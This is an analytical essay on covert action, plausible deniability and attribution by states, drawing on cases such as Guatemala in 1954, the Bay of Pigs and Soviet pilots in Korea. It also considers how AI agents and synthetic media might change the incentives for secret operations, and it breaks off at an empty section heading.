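# AI, Deniability and Covert Action by States

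## What makes an action covert, deniable or attributed

In a covert action, a state tries to influence events in another country while hiding its role or refusing to admit it. Methods range from planting news stories and making secret payments to sabotage and arming rebel movements. States have done such things for hundreds of years, as Cormac and Aldrich (2018) point out in *Grey is the new black*, but the term became common only after the Second World War, when intelligence services became professional.

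The word "covert" fits Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 rather badly. At the end of February, soldiers in green uniforms without insignia occupied the Ukrainian peninsula's parliament and airports. For some weeks Moscow denied having sent them, but few governments believed it. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) write in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* that there was hardly any question where these "little green men" came from. President Vladimir Putin admitted Russian involvement in Ukraine after the operations had ended, but still distinguished regular soldiers from covert operatives. Whether an operation carried out in such plain view counts as covert depends on the definition and on whom the denial is for.

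### The American definitions

Most writers start from American definitions because the United States put its own in writing early. On 18 June 1948, the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, issued directive NSC 10/2. It replaced a December 1947 order that had put the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in charge of "psychological warfare". The U.S. State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* traces the change to officials at the Departments of State and Defense who disliked the agency's first efforts.

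The directive, whose full text the CIA (1994) later reprinted, set two conditions for a covert operation. The government had to plan and carry it out so that American responsibility was "not evident to unauthorized persons". If the operation was exposed, the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The drafters evidently expected some operations to be exposed. The idea of plausible deniability, a sponsor's ability to deny an act and be believed by the audience that matters, comes from this second condition. The directive's list of methods included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas, but excluded espionage, fighting by recognised military forces, and deception in support of military operations.

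Congress defined covert action in law in 1991, in response to the Iran–Contra affair. The Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and spent the proceeds on the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an activity of the US government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". No earlier American statute had defined the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013), and Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, thinks this was arguably the first statute anywhere to do so openly.

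The American legal definition of covert action no longer includes the word "plausibly" and now depends on intention. An operation that is widely reported in the press is still covert in law if its planners meant to hide the American role. Congress provided for such exposure in a 2014 amendment, which requires the president to keep a written plan for responding to the unauthorised disclosure of each type of activity.

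The statute also excludes intelligence collection, law enforcement, routine support for other agencies' overt work, and "traditional" diplomatic and military activities. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, explains that traditional military activities are operations under a military chain of command, in a current or expected conflict where the United States publicly acknowledges its overall role. A single operation within such a conflict may still be secret. In 2018 Congress affirmed that clandestine military operations in cyberspace could fall under the same exclusion, so an American cyber operation can look like covert action in every respect and not be covert action in American law. Other countries, as Warner remarks, have not copied this division, and it hinders comparison between states more than it helps. The broader sense, an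 act meant to influence events abroad whose sponsor stays hidden or unacknowledged, suits that comparison better.

That sense still excludes a clandestine operation, which its sponsor means to keep from notice altogether. A spy who copies a document wants nobody to notice, whereas a saboteur who blows up a bridge can only hope that nobody proves who sent him. Warner reads the same distinction into the American statute, in which covert activity has visible effects and a hidden sponsor, while clandestine activity is meant to hide both cause and effect. One campaign can contain both. The Russian operation against the 2016 US presidential election began with the secret theft of emails, which was espionage, and became covert action when the emails appeared in public.

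Secret diplomacy is harder to classify. Warner uses the scholar Len Scott's term "clandestine diplomacy" for deniable talks with an adversary, often held through intelligence officers. In 1943, for example, the United States and Britain publicly demanded unconditional surrender from the Axis powers while their officers negotiated with the Italian king's government over leaving the war. Warner treats such talks as a type of covert action because the two often go together and both need secrecy. But the adversary knows who is speaking and has agreed to listen, and the talks are kept secret from everyone else, including colleagues and allies who might wreck them. It therefore seems clearer to separate such talks from operations carried out against somebody.

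### Apparent and acknowledged

Cormac and Aldrich separate two conditions that the American wording combines, "apparent" and "acknowledged". An operation is apparent when outsiders can see who is behind it, and acknowledged when the sponsor officially admits it. Combining these two distinctions gives a grid with four cells.

| | Sponsor does not acknowledge it | Sponsor acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|
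| **Sponsor not apparent** | US arms sales to Iran, before their exposure in 1986 | US wartime secret contacts in Thailand, which the sponsor itself publicised soon after the war |
| **Sponsor apparent** | Russian troops in Crimea, early 2014 | US-led invasion of Iraq, 2003 |

The top-right cell covers a sponsor who admits its role, and so makes it apparent, before outsiders have worked it out. For example, Warner notes that the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service, publicised its clandestine diplomacy in Thailand and North Africa within months of the war's end. Placing this case here is a judgement, since some outsiders may already have guessed.

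Operations can also move between cells over time. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007 and kept silent about it for more than a decade. Cormac and Aldrich complain that most definitions don't specify how long a sponsor must stay hidden for an operation to count as covert. Warner holds that secrecy has to last until the mission succeeds, after which the need for it lessens and sometimes disappears. After the Second World War, a British cabinet secretary thought that deniability had to last much longer in peacetime than the short period that had been enough in war.

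The lines of the grid are not sharp either. Between admission and denial, a state can officially neither confirm nor deny its role, or go further and hint at it. During the war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, Reagan hinted openly that the United States was helping the resistance to Soviet forces, and American senators toured the Afghan–Pakistani border. Cormac and Aldrich call that operation "barely unacknowledged".

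They argue more broadly that a great many operations scholars have treated as secret successes belong in the bottom-left cell, apparent but unacknowledged. They call this condition implausible deniability, in which the sponsor keeps denying its role, or says nothing, though its identity is an open secret. Their evidence is mostly historical. Before CIA-trained exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, several American newspapers had described the training camps in Florida and Guatemala. Paramilitary operations elsewhere involved "secret armies" of up to 40,000 people. When Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent the men in charge of it a Christmas card. As archives of the former Soviet bloc have opened, historians have found that Soviet intelligence knew of many Western operations at the time.

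In 1964 a British government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which the British hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved", from "deniable" ones. For a deniable operation, the committee accepted that Britain had probably connived and that there might be some arguable evidence of this. It asked only whether ministers would find it "politically feasible to deny complicity in public statements", for instance in the House of Commons or at the United Nations. This is a political question, so better evidence would not necessarily change the answer.

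Nobody can say with much confidence how common the case is. Operations that stayed hidden are missing from the count, as Cormac and Aldrich concede, so the proportion of exposed ones among those that historians can study is bound to be too high. Their argument is strongest for paramilitary operations, where thousands of armed men are difficult to hide, and weaker for a bribe or a forged letter. Warner draws nearly the opposite lesson from exposure. He argues that covert action works only while it is small and plausibly deniable, and that its sponsors get "failure and notoriety" once it is exposed. The Bay of Pigs supports his view, but Afghanistan counts against it, because American aid continued there for years under a denial that hardly anyone took seriously. The historical record does establish that an exposed operation has not necessarily failed, and that a sponsor can lose its secrecy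 and still see a use in refusing to admit anything.

### Whom a denial protects

A denial may protect the state or its leader. Treverton, a former Senate intelligence investigator whom Cormac and Aldrich quote, described early American covert action as designed to let the government argue that it had not been involved, "and failing that, at least the President". Political scientists now treat these aims as two separate models of plausible deniability.

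In the state model, the government as a whole denies responsibility for the operation, mainly because of how rivals and other states might respond if it confessed. Captured agents, foreign intelligence services, journalists, talkative allies and others can expose the operation. The model is fairly compatible with democracy, because the leader can hide an operation from the world and still answer for it to domestic oversight institutions.

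In the executive model, subordinates shield the leader from blame, and the audience is domestic. Iran–Contra is the standard example. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified in 1987 that he had kept the diversion of money to the Contras from the president so that Reagan could deny knowing about it. There are few sources of exposure because only a small circle knows what the leader approved. This model conflicts with democracy because voters and legislators cannot hold a leader responsible for a decision that his staff deliberately kept him out of.

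American law restricts the second kind of denial but not the first. Since 1974 the CIA has needed a presidential "finding", a formal decision that the operation is important to national security, before spending money on covert action. A 1991 statute requires the finding to be put in writing within 48 hours of the decision, with a signed copy for the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees. A president who obeys the law can still lie to the world about what his government did, but he can no longer plausibly tell those committees that he didn't know about it.

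### Deniability, uncertainty and the audiences of denial

Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from doubt about who did something, though people often treat the two as the same. They define certainty as how confidently others can identify an attacker. Deniability is a political condition that the attacker creates, usually by choosing an actor or a means that puts some distance between itself and the act, such as soldiers without insignia, a militia or a cyber operation. China's maritime militia, for example, sails in purpose-built "fishing boats", but observers have little doubt about whose they are. In 2019 Iran denied any part in an attack on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence to the contrary. Sukin and Hedgecock count silence as an implicit denial, so Israel's conduct after the 2007 strike is also an example. They also test how such denials affect the wish to retaliate,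 in experiments with American military cadets.

The distinction is useful, but Cormac and Aldrich's examples make it look clearer than it was to observers at the time. They report that mainstream Western news organisations respectfully passed on Moscow's flat denials of military involvement in Ukraine, despite ample evidence of it. A foreign ministry with satellite photographs could be much more certain about an event than someone reading a newspaper the same day. Whether a denial is plausible therefore depends on who is judging it.

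The target government is often the least deceived. Its intelligence service may have identified the sponsor early, as Nasser's evidently had, and a denial then serves more to spare both sides an open quarrel than to mislead it. The target's public knows less, and its government may be unable to inform it. Sukin and Hedgecock note that in cyber cases, attackers can exploit the fact that few non-experts understand the evidence.

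The sponsor's own public is also an audience, and governments sometimes want it to know about an operation. Unnamed American officials leaked details of the drone campaign in Yemen, which informed voters and built support, while the government formally acknowledged nothing. The last audience is third states, which may have to decide whether to condemn the action, impose sanctions or help the victim. A denial gives reluctant states an excuse not to act. The British formula of 1964 covered two of these audiences by mentioning the Commons and the United Nations.

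An audience can also infer secret action from its results. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) presents a formal model in which a government can reach the same goal by a public action, which the audience sees, or by a secret one, which it detects only with some probability. The audience objects more to the secret means. If the goal is reached and the audience has seen no public action that would explain it, it becomes suspicious, even if the operatives left no trace. A cover story is therefore useful because it gives an innocent explanation for an event that everyone can see.

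### Attribution as three questions

Attributing an act means identifying who was responsible for it. This involves at least three questions: which machine or person carried it out, which organisation that person worked for, and which government, if any, gave the order.

When someone breaks into a ministry's computers, investigators may trace the intrusion to a particular server without learning who was using it, because intruders often work through other people's machines. The intruders' tools, working habits and choice of victims may then suggest a group that the investigators have met before. Showing that a government ordered the attack may take an informant or an intercepted message, because the traces of any such order are inside that government. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the next unanswered. A false flag is an operation built to look like someone else's work,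 so that investigators confidently blame the wrong organisation or government.

Much deniability comes from the use of proxies, groups that act for a state while remaining formally separate from it. Sukin and Hedgecock observe that even when the relationship is known, outsiders may be unable to tell how far the sponsor directed a particular act. The sponsor can disown the group, claim that it disobeyed, or decline to answer. After the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, the Houthis, a Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, claimed responsibility, which gave Iran's denial some support. But a victim may decide that it does not matter whether the state ordered the act. Under the doctrine of President George W. Bush, the United States held states responsible for armed groups operating from their territory, whether or not anyone could show that those states had directed them.

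All this concerns technical attribution, which means establishing from evidence who carried out an operation and for whom. Public attribution is a government's decision to publicly name the responsible party, and it does not always follow technical attribution. A government that can answer all three questions may still stay silent, because publishing the proof would show how it detected the intruder or draw attention to weaknesses it has not yet repaired. Both it and its rival may also stay silent to keep the conflict limited, which scholars call tacit collusion.

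### Terms from artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on these questions mainly through AI agents, open-weight models and synthetic media. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of steps with little direction from the person who set the task. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers without the developer seeing how they use it. Synthetic media are text, images, sound or video generated or altered with AI, such as a forged recording of a minister or comments from a thousand invented citizens.

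## Why states choose to act covertly

Covert attempts to overthrow governments often fail, and Michael Poznansky's book *In the Shadow of International Law* gives several reasons, according to Erica De Bruin's review for the Modern War Institute. A government that has to hide its part in an operation cannot send its own army, and it usually depends on local allies who have aims of their own. Few people see the plans, so few can find faults in them. Leaders who expect secrecy to soften the consequences of failure also accept riskier operations. Yet governments have chosen secrecy far more often than open intervention, even against countries they could easily have invaded.

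### The American record

The most complete figures cover the United States during the Cold War. For *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) searched government archives and presidential libraries for every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. In *Roundtable 13-3*, a debate with O'Rourke about the book, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) report that she counted an attempt as successful if a government backed by the United States took power. By that standard, 25 of the covert attempts (39 per cent) succeeded, compared with about two thirds of the overt ones.

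The comparison between overt and covert success rates is weak because it includes only six overt interventions, four of which succeeded. If one of those four had failed, the overt success rate would have been half. Presidents also tended to intervene openly where they cared most about winning, so greater effort, rather than the lack of secrecy, may explain some of the difference. Covert success rates also varied widely by target. Operations against governments that were already military adversaries, mostly in the Soviet bloc, failed eighteen times before American-backed rebels prevailed in Afghanistan. Other covert attempts succeeded about half the time.

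The coding can understate or overstate success. Jenna Jordan, one of the reviewers, points out that some operations in Eastern Europe may have aimed only to make Soviet control more expensive, in which case a government's survival does not prove that they failed. The coding also counts an operation as a full success when the friendly government would have taken power anyway. O'Rourke's examples of real success include Italy, France and Japan, where the United States backed leaders who were already popular. Even after successful operations, the new governments were no less likely to enter a militarised dispute with the United States over the following decade than countries it had left alone. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to do so.

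O'Rourke argues that policymakers tried covert action so often, despite these odds, because they thought secrecy lowered the chance of success moderately and the cost dramatically. If success is worth V and a covert attempt has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding, the attempt is worth making whenever it costs less than 0.39V. It is better than an overt attempt whenever it saves more than about 0.27V, the value of the reduction in the chance of success from acting covertly. A rich country could afford many such attempts, particularly as local fighters bore most of the danger. O'Rourke adds that covert action lets a leader act without committing troops, and that small operations tend to grow once begun.

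The Modern War Institute's *The Appeal of Covert Action* gives a psychological explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. On this view, leaders accept much less risk when they try to improve on the status quo, for example by removing a hostile government, so they would prefer covert action as the smaller commitment.

All this explains why governments prefer small operations, but not why they deny them. A government can arm rebels openly with about the same money and weapons, a point Poznansky makes against the view that covert action is inherently cheaper.

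### The motives for hiding

The most obvious reason to act covertly is surprise, since a target cannot prepare for an attack it does not see coming. Secrecy also protects the people carrying out the attack. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, includes surprise among the usual reasons for covert intervention. But surprise alone does not explain why sponsors have denied their role for years, because a government that wanted only surprise could admit its role once a coup had begun.

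Many scholars argue that leaders act covertly because of their own voters. This argument assumes that the public dislikes foreign interventions, would punish a leader who began one openly, and will probably not hear of a secret one. If the public does find out, it may object to the secrecy as well as the intervention. Myrick (2020), cited by Joseph and Malis, found that Americans generally disapprove of their leaders acting covertly, even when the action itself is held constant.

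The first assumption is the weakest, because publics do not always oppose the use of force. Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, which Cormac and Aldrich attribute to his having looked ready to act. In the 1950s an American assistant secretary of state feared that an aroused public would make "embarrassing demands" for open action against Guatemala. Similarly, De Bruin suggests that leaders who intervene openly may come under pressure from their constituents not to back down. Secrecy might then serve to keep a leader free to stop, rather than to hide a war from a public that opposes it.

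A narrower domestic motive is to protect the leader personally, as in the executive model of deniability. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, said that covert actions were designed so that "these things did not explode in the President's face". This protection requires that subordinates can act without a traceable order and that the public accepts that they did. Joshua Rovner, who introduced the roundtable with Grauer and colleagues, suggests that this motive may explain why leaders order operations that are unlikely to succeed, since they risk less if they can disclaim a disaster. It does not explain why the state itself denies involvement, because a government could admit an operation and dismiss the official who ran it. It also fits poorly with the timing of American operations, since the presidential findings required since 1974 removed much of this protection, yet the United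 States began sixteen new covert attempts at regime change in the last decade of the Cold War.

Poznansky's own explanation is that states act covertly to avoid openly breaking international law. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against another state's territory or political independence, and the charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, also prohibited political and economic interference. Poznansky (2020), in *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention*, argues that an open breach would have made other governments doubt the United States' promises and made it look hypocritical for breaking rules it urged on everyone else. Leaders therefore intervened openly when they had a legal excuse and covertly when they did not.

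He finds the pattern in Latin America. By one count, the United States intervened there militarily at least 35 times between the Spanish–American War of 1898 and the mid-1930s, often to change governments. During the Cold War, it pursued regime change in the region openly three times and covertly eighteen times. In two of the open cases, the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, American officials could claim to be rescuing their own citizens. Once the operations were under way, officials also presented them as support for regional organisations.

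These were also large invasions, with 21,000 and 8,000 troops, and De Bruin objects that presidents may have acted openly because they thought more was at stake. The contrast with the period before 1945 has a similar weakness. The CIA and the rivalry with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union both date from the few years after the Charter, so other things changed besides the law.

Later cases fit the theory even less well. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq openly without authorisation from the Security Council, and Poznansky accepts that this may mark a limit to his argument. He cites American support for rebels in Syria as evidence for his theory, because the programme was covert and got round legal restrictions. *Our covert regime change wars* (2021), an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues instead that the programme was never very covert and that Obama publicised it to satisfy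 interventionists at home. Obama also seemed willing to attack the Syrian government openly in the summer of 2013. The legal motive looks strong for American policy in Latin America during the Cold War and much less certain elsewhere.

All these explanations assume that exposure harms the sponsor. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that a government may want certain people to notice its covert operations. Local allies and rival governments tend to see an operation that the wider public doesn't, and they can draw conclusions about how determined the sponsor is. The message is believable because the sponsor has spent money and weapons it cannot recover, and has risked a stronger response from its rival and political trouble at home. Carson and Yarhi-Milo used declassified records to trace Soviet and American aid to the warring sides in Angola and Afghanistan, and found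 that allies and adversaries did draw such conclusions. The CIA's Frank Wisner described the purpose of covert operations in Indonesia in the 1950s as holding President Sukarno's "feet to the fire", which was unlikely to work unless Sukarno felt the pressure.

O'Rourke doubts that covert action sends such a clear message. Open intervention demands more of the sponsor and carries greater risks, so a rival might take secrecy as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that this depends on the alternatives. If everyone knows that open war is out of the question, a rival will compare covert aid with doing nothing, and the aid will look resolute. This argument is reasonable for countries under Soviet protection, but less so for Guatemala or Chile, where the United States could have invaded but preferred to avoid the consequences. Even if a rival noticed an operation and drew a conclusion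 from it, that does not establish that the sponsor chose secrecy to send a message.

The remaining explanation is that rivals hide their own actions, and keep quiet about each other's, to prevent a limited conflict from escalating. The political scientist Austin Carson has developed this explanation, known as escalation control, most fully.

### Explaining away a success

The cover stories that Joseph and Malis describe are meant for an audience that infers secret action from its results. In their model, a scrupulous leader never uses covert action because she finds it too objectionable, while an unscrupulous leader uses it when the gain is worth the risk. The audience, which could be voters or foreign governments, cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but initially believes she is more likely scrupulous than not. It sees whether she took public action and whether the policy succeeded,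 and it detects any covert action with a probability that Joseph and Malis call transparency. It then rewards the leader if it still thinks she is probably scrupulous, and punishes her otherwise.

Some invented numbers illustrate the inference. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the leader is scrupulous, and she takes no public action. A scrupulous leader never acts covertly and succeeds by luck one time in ten, while an unscrupulous leader always acts covertly and succeeds six times in ten. If transparency, the chance that covert action is exposed, is 80 per cent and she succeeds with no exposure, Bayes' rule puts the chance that she is scrupulous at about 66 per cent, and she escapes punishment. If transparency is only 20 per cent, the same success lowers that chance to about 33 per cent. The audience then punishes her without direct evidence, because a lack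 of exposure is only weak evidence of innocence when covert action is rarely exposed.

The leader's best strategy therefore depends on transparency. When transparency is high, she avoids covert action. When it is moderate, she sometimes acts covertly without using a public measure as a disguise. When it is low, she sometimes adds such a measure, such as sanctions, that she privately expects to achieve nothing. If the covert action succeeds, the audience can attribute the result to the sanctions. The public measure initially raises suspicion by drawing attention to the quarrel, and it helps her only if the covert action succeeds.

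Joseph and Malis test this on Guatemala. In August 1953 President Eisenhower authorised Operation PBSUCCESS to remove President Jacobo Arbenz, whose land reforms hurt American commercial interests and whose government included communists. The CIA trained and armed 480 Guatemalans in neighbouring countries, bribed politicians and officers, and ran a propaganda campaign to persuade Arbenz's supporters that resistance was hopeless. Arbenz resigned on 27 June 1954.

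Throughout this, the United States publicly denounced Arbenz. It pushed an anticommunist resolution at an OAS conference in March 1954. When a ship brought Arbenz weapons from Czechoslovakia in May, Eisenhower expressed outrage and imposed a naval blockade, while the CIA's director exaggerated the size of the cargo to get the attention of Congress and the press. The CIA had been planning to plant a Soviet arms cache and pretend to discover it, but the real shipment made that unnecessary.

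Joseph and Malis dispute the usual explanation, that Washington was using every form of pressure it had, because some of the publicity made the operation harder. It attracted American journalists while the CIA was directing the plot from a secret base in Florida, and officials had warned that fierce speeches by Americans might alienate Guatemalan nationalists who were not communists. The planners also worried that people would infer American involvement without direct proof. Wisner wrote that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material", and proposed to "cry wolf several times" before the invasion. His subordinates thought diplomatic statements would make no difference to the coup but still wanted ambassadors to make them.

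An official report, later released to the press, credited American diplomacy with helping to bring Arbenz down. The cover story seems to have worked well enough. The historian Taylor, who reviewed the affair in 1956, found no clear proof that American officials had joined the plot, and gave weight to the blockade and to American manoeuvres at the United Nations. Others still suspected the CIA, but the backlash Eisenhower had feared did not come.

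This is good evidence that officials worried about circumstantial suspicion, but weaker evidence that they took public measures for that reason, because the remark about useless statements concerns speeches, and a blockade could actually have kept weapons from Arbenz. The CIA also had other disguises, including arms bought from the Dominican Republic so that suspicion would fall there.

Joseph and Malis also looked for the pattern in 157 countries between 1947 and 1989, using the density of a country's media as a measure of transparency. In the quarter of cases with the least media, the United States threatened or imposed sanctions in 8 per cent of those where it was also intervening covertly and in 2 per cent of the rest. In the quarter with the most media, it did so in 3.5 per cent of cases with covert intervention and 8 per cent of those without. This reversal fits the model, but the first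 pair of figures could also arise if Washington used both sanctions and covert intervention more often against governments it disliked.

### The Bay of Pigs

The invasion of Cuba in April 1961 is a useful test because many of the planning documents are public. The CIA began organising Cuban exiles against Fidel Castro in March 1960, under Eisenhower, and Kennedy inherited the plan. He insisted that nobody should be able to connect the landing with the United States, and reduced the operation to make US involvement easier to hide.

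The air attacks were weakened most. According to a CIA official history, planners had already cut the landing-day strikes from fifteen aircraft to five when Washington cancelled them the night before. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (Cabell)*, recalled going to the Secretary of State's home at 4:30 on the morning of the landing to ask for fighters to protect the ships. The Secretary telephoned Kennedy, who refused. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days.

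Another volume of the CIA history calls deniability the "strangling cord" that ensured the failure. The CIA had an interest in blaming a condition that politicians had imposed on it. In extracts published by the National Security Archive (2026), the agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, put more of the blame on the agency itself. It had no evidence that many Cubans could or would join the invaders, so sending fifteen aircraft instead of five might have made little difference to the outcome. The press had also exposed the preparations, so secrecy restricted the operation without hiding it, and Kirkpatrick called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion".

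Concern about international law has the most direct support of the proposed motives. In February 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wrote that the United States could seize Cuba, but that doing so would show it was unwilling to keep its treaties when they conflicted with its interests. Thomas Mann, an assistant secretary of state, cited the articles of the UN Charter that an intervention would breach. Eisenhower complained that without the Organization of American States (OAS) "and its abhorrence of intervention" he would already be thinking of building up forces at Guantánamo, the American base in Cuba. The CIA's historian wrote that the agency got the job because of fear of censure by the UN or the OAS. But legal and political worries are hard to separate here, because Mann also feared that the United States would lose its leadership in the hemisphere.

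The law may also explain why Kennedy went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion after newspapers had described the training camps. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, later said that it had remained "technically deniable" throughout the invasion. Such deniability would not fool a newspaper reader, but it could help a diplomat answer a charge at the UN.

The need for surprise explains little of the secrecy around the Bay of Pigs invasion, since the planners kept protecting American deniability after the first air raids on 15 April had alerted Castro. The desire to shield the president explains it only in part. Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility, though he also accepted the resignations of Bissell and of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, before either official inquiry had reported. The desire to send Castro a message also fits poorly, because he would have had to see American involvement,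 which Burke and Mann treated as a danger.

There are traces of a cover story that would have blamed Castro's fall on Cuba's economy. Eisenhower ended Cuba's sugar quota and broke off diplomatic relations in the months before the Bay of Pigs invasion, although the CIA had privately advised that the Soviet Union would limit the economic damage. In January 1961 a Cuban exile leader publicly predicted that economic paralysis would bring Castro down within three months. Had the invasion succeeded, some people might have believed that the economy had brought him down.

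### Speed, intensity and control

The Bay of Pigs planners could not make the operation bigger without making it easier to trace. Lennart Maschmeyer describes a more general limit of this kind in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an article about cyber operations. He uses "subversion" to mean secretly exploiting an adversary's systems and turning them against it. A sponsor wants such an operation to be fast, to have a large effect, and to stay under control, meaning that it does what the sponsor intended and isn't discovered too soon. Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these tends to worsen the others.

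An intruder works inside a system that belongs to someone else. He has to learn how it functions before he can make it do something its owners never intended, and learning takes time. If he hurries, he understands less and makes mistakes. If he wants a larger effect, he has to reach more of the system or more sensitive parts of it, which increases the chance that the owners notice or that the effect spreads where he didn't want it.

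Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. The intruders who cut off electricity in 2015 and 2016 prepared for many months, and the outages lasted hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread around the world and hit companies in Russia as well. These cases fit the argument well, but they come from one sponsor and one conflict. The trilemma is also a tendency that a skilled or lucky operator can sometimes overcome.

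### Which motives AI strengthens

How AI changes these calculations is a matter of inference, because the evidence for them comes from operations that people planned and carried out.

AI's clearest effect on covert action is to reduce the number of people who know about it. AI agents have already done much of the work in some cyber intrusions, and a government that used them for hacking or propaganda would need fewer operators, translators and contractors who might talk to a journalist or defect. This helps most with work done at a computer, and less with an invasion by exiles or a coup, which would still need exiles to fight or officers willing to join.

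Fewer leaks would not make a sponsor proportionately safer from blame. In Joseph and Malis's model, a lower chance of direct exposure makes the audience more willing to judge by results. If people believe a state can act abroad without witnesses, they have more reason to suspect it whenever a rival suffers a setback that benefits it, even one it did not cause. States would then probably use more cover stories, and innocent states would find it harder to clear themselves.

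By the arithmetic above, an operation that costs a hundredth of what success is worth makes sense if its chance of success is above one per cent. Cheap AI labour would therefore make many operations worth attempting even though they would probably fail, and would open them to governments that could never have paid for dozens of failures as the United States did. Jon Lindsay drew this conclusion about information technology generally in his contribution to the Rovner and colleagues roundtable. He expected cheaper tools to attract less committed sponsors, and so to produce more attempts at influence but less actual influence. AI also lets a sponsor run many such attempts at once, and some would succeed by chance even if each was weak.

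If AI made covert operations cheap, they would be weaker signals of a government's resolve, since rivals find such signals believable partly because the sponsor has spent something it cannot get back. The risk of retaliation could still make the signal from a very cheap operation credible. The legal motive for secrecy stays much the same. AI does not change what the UN Charter forbids, but it may make a hidden breach cheaper relative to an open one.

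It is harder to say whether AI relaxes Maschmeyer's trilemma. It could if agents studied unfamiliar systems much faster than people can without making more mistakes, because the trade-off between speed and control comes from slow learning. But a sponsor could also lose control of an agent that acts without close direction, and the target can use AI to find intruders sooner. At first, AI seems more likely to make weak operations cheap than to make strong ones quick and precise. A series of operations that sponsors prepared in days, and that did serious damage to the intended targets and nobody else, would be better evidence that AI had relaxed the trilemma than a rise in the number of attacks, which should happen either way.

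## Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Soviet and American pilots fought each other over North Korea from November 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, and neither government told its public. Soviet secrecy is fairly easy to understand, because an open attack on American forces could have started a much larger war. American silence is harder to explain, because the Truman administration blamed Moscow for almost everything else about the war and could have embarrassed the Soviet Union by publishing what it knew.

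### The air war over Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States led a UN force to defend it. By October that force was advancing through the North towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to stay out. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993) quotes a briefing paper of 12 October whose writers thought Soviet leaders would not risk war merely to avoid defeat in Korea.

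Less than three weeks later, swept-wing jets attacked UN aircraft over the Yalu. The historian Xiaoming Zhang, quoted in The Washington Times (2003), dates the attack to 1 November and says the pilots were Russian, although official American accounts identified them as Chinese. The jets were MiG-15s, technically superior to the American F-80 and F-84 fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*.

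Stalin had sent the Soviet pilots reluctantly because he feared a war with the United States, the historian Kathryn Weathersby explains in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*. But Chinese troops were entering Korea across the Yalu bridges, and China had few pilots who could protect them. The Soviet aircraft therefore carried Chinese markings, and the pilots wore Chinese uniforms. Commanders told them not to speak Russian on the radio. Weathersby says they were to speak Korean instead, while Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, repeats Carson's account of pilots who had memorised a set of Chinese words. One veteran recalled that this worked until the first real fight, when they forgot both the Chinese and the Russian, "except for dirty language".

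The more important precaution was to keep the pilots away from territory that UN forces held, where a crash might leave wreckage or a prisoner. Their commander described the permitted area in a closing report, *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953, Wilson Center Digital Archive). At first the fighters had to stay within the line of the Yalu and the coast. As the communist armies moved south, the fighters also covered targets up to 75 kilometres inside North Korea.

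Sources differ on how many people took part, partly because they count different things. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a debate about Carson's 2018 book *Secret Wars*, the political scientist John Schuessler puts the number in air combat and anti-aircraft roles at 40,000 to 70,000. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites CIA reports from late 1951 and early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. Lineer puts the air corps at 26,000 in mid-1951. He also found that American officials later agreed on up to 20,000 Soviet troops in Korea itself that summer, and up to 10,000 in May 1953. The largest estimate probably covers everyone who served during the war, since the corps regularly rotated its divisions, while the others cover only those present at one time.

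Only a small share of these people flew. Until June 1951 the corps could use about two regiments in combat, with up to 60 crews. From July, when it had another airfield, it could use five regiments with 120 to 150 crews.

By the end, the corps's fighters claimed to have shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft while losing 319 of their own and 110 pilots. By their own count, they shot down nearly eight aircraft for each one they lost up to January 1952, and about two afterwards. Such claims are rarely reliable, since a pilot in a fast fight can mistake a damaged aircraft for a destroyed one, and two pilots can claim the same one. An American who listened to the battles recalled in American Heritage that his side had won "hands down". The corps's figure for its own losses is probably more reliable than its figure for American ones.

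### What Washington knew and why it kept quiet

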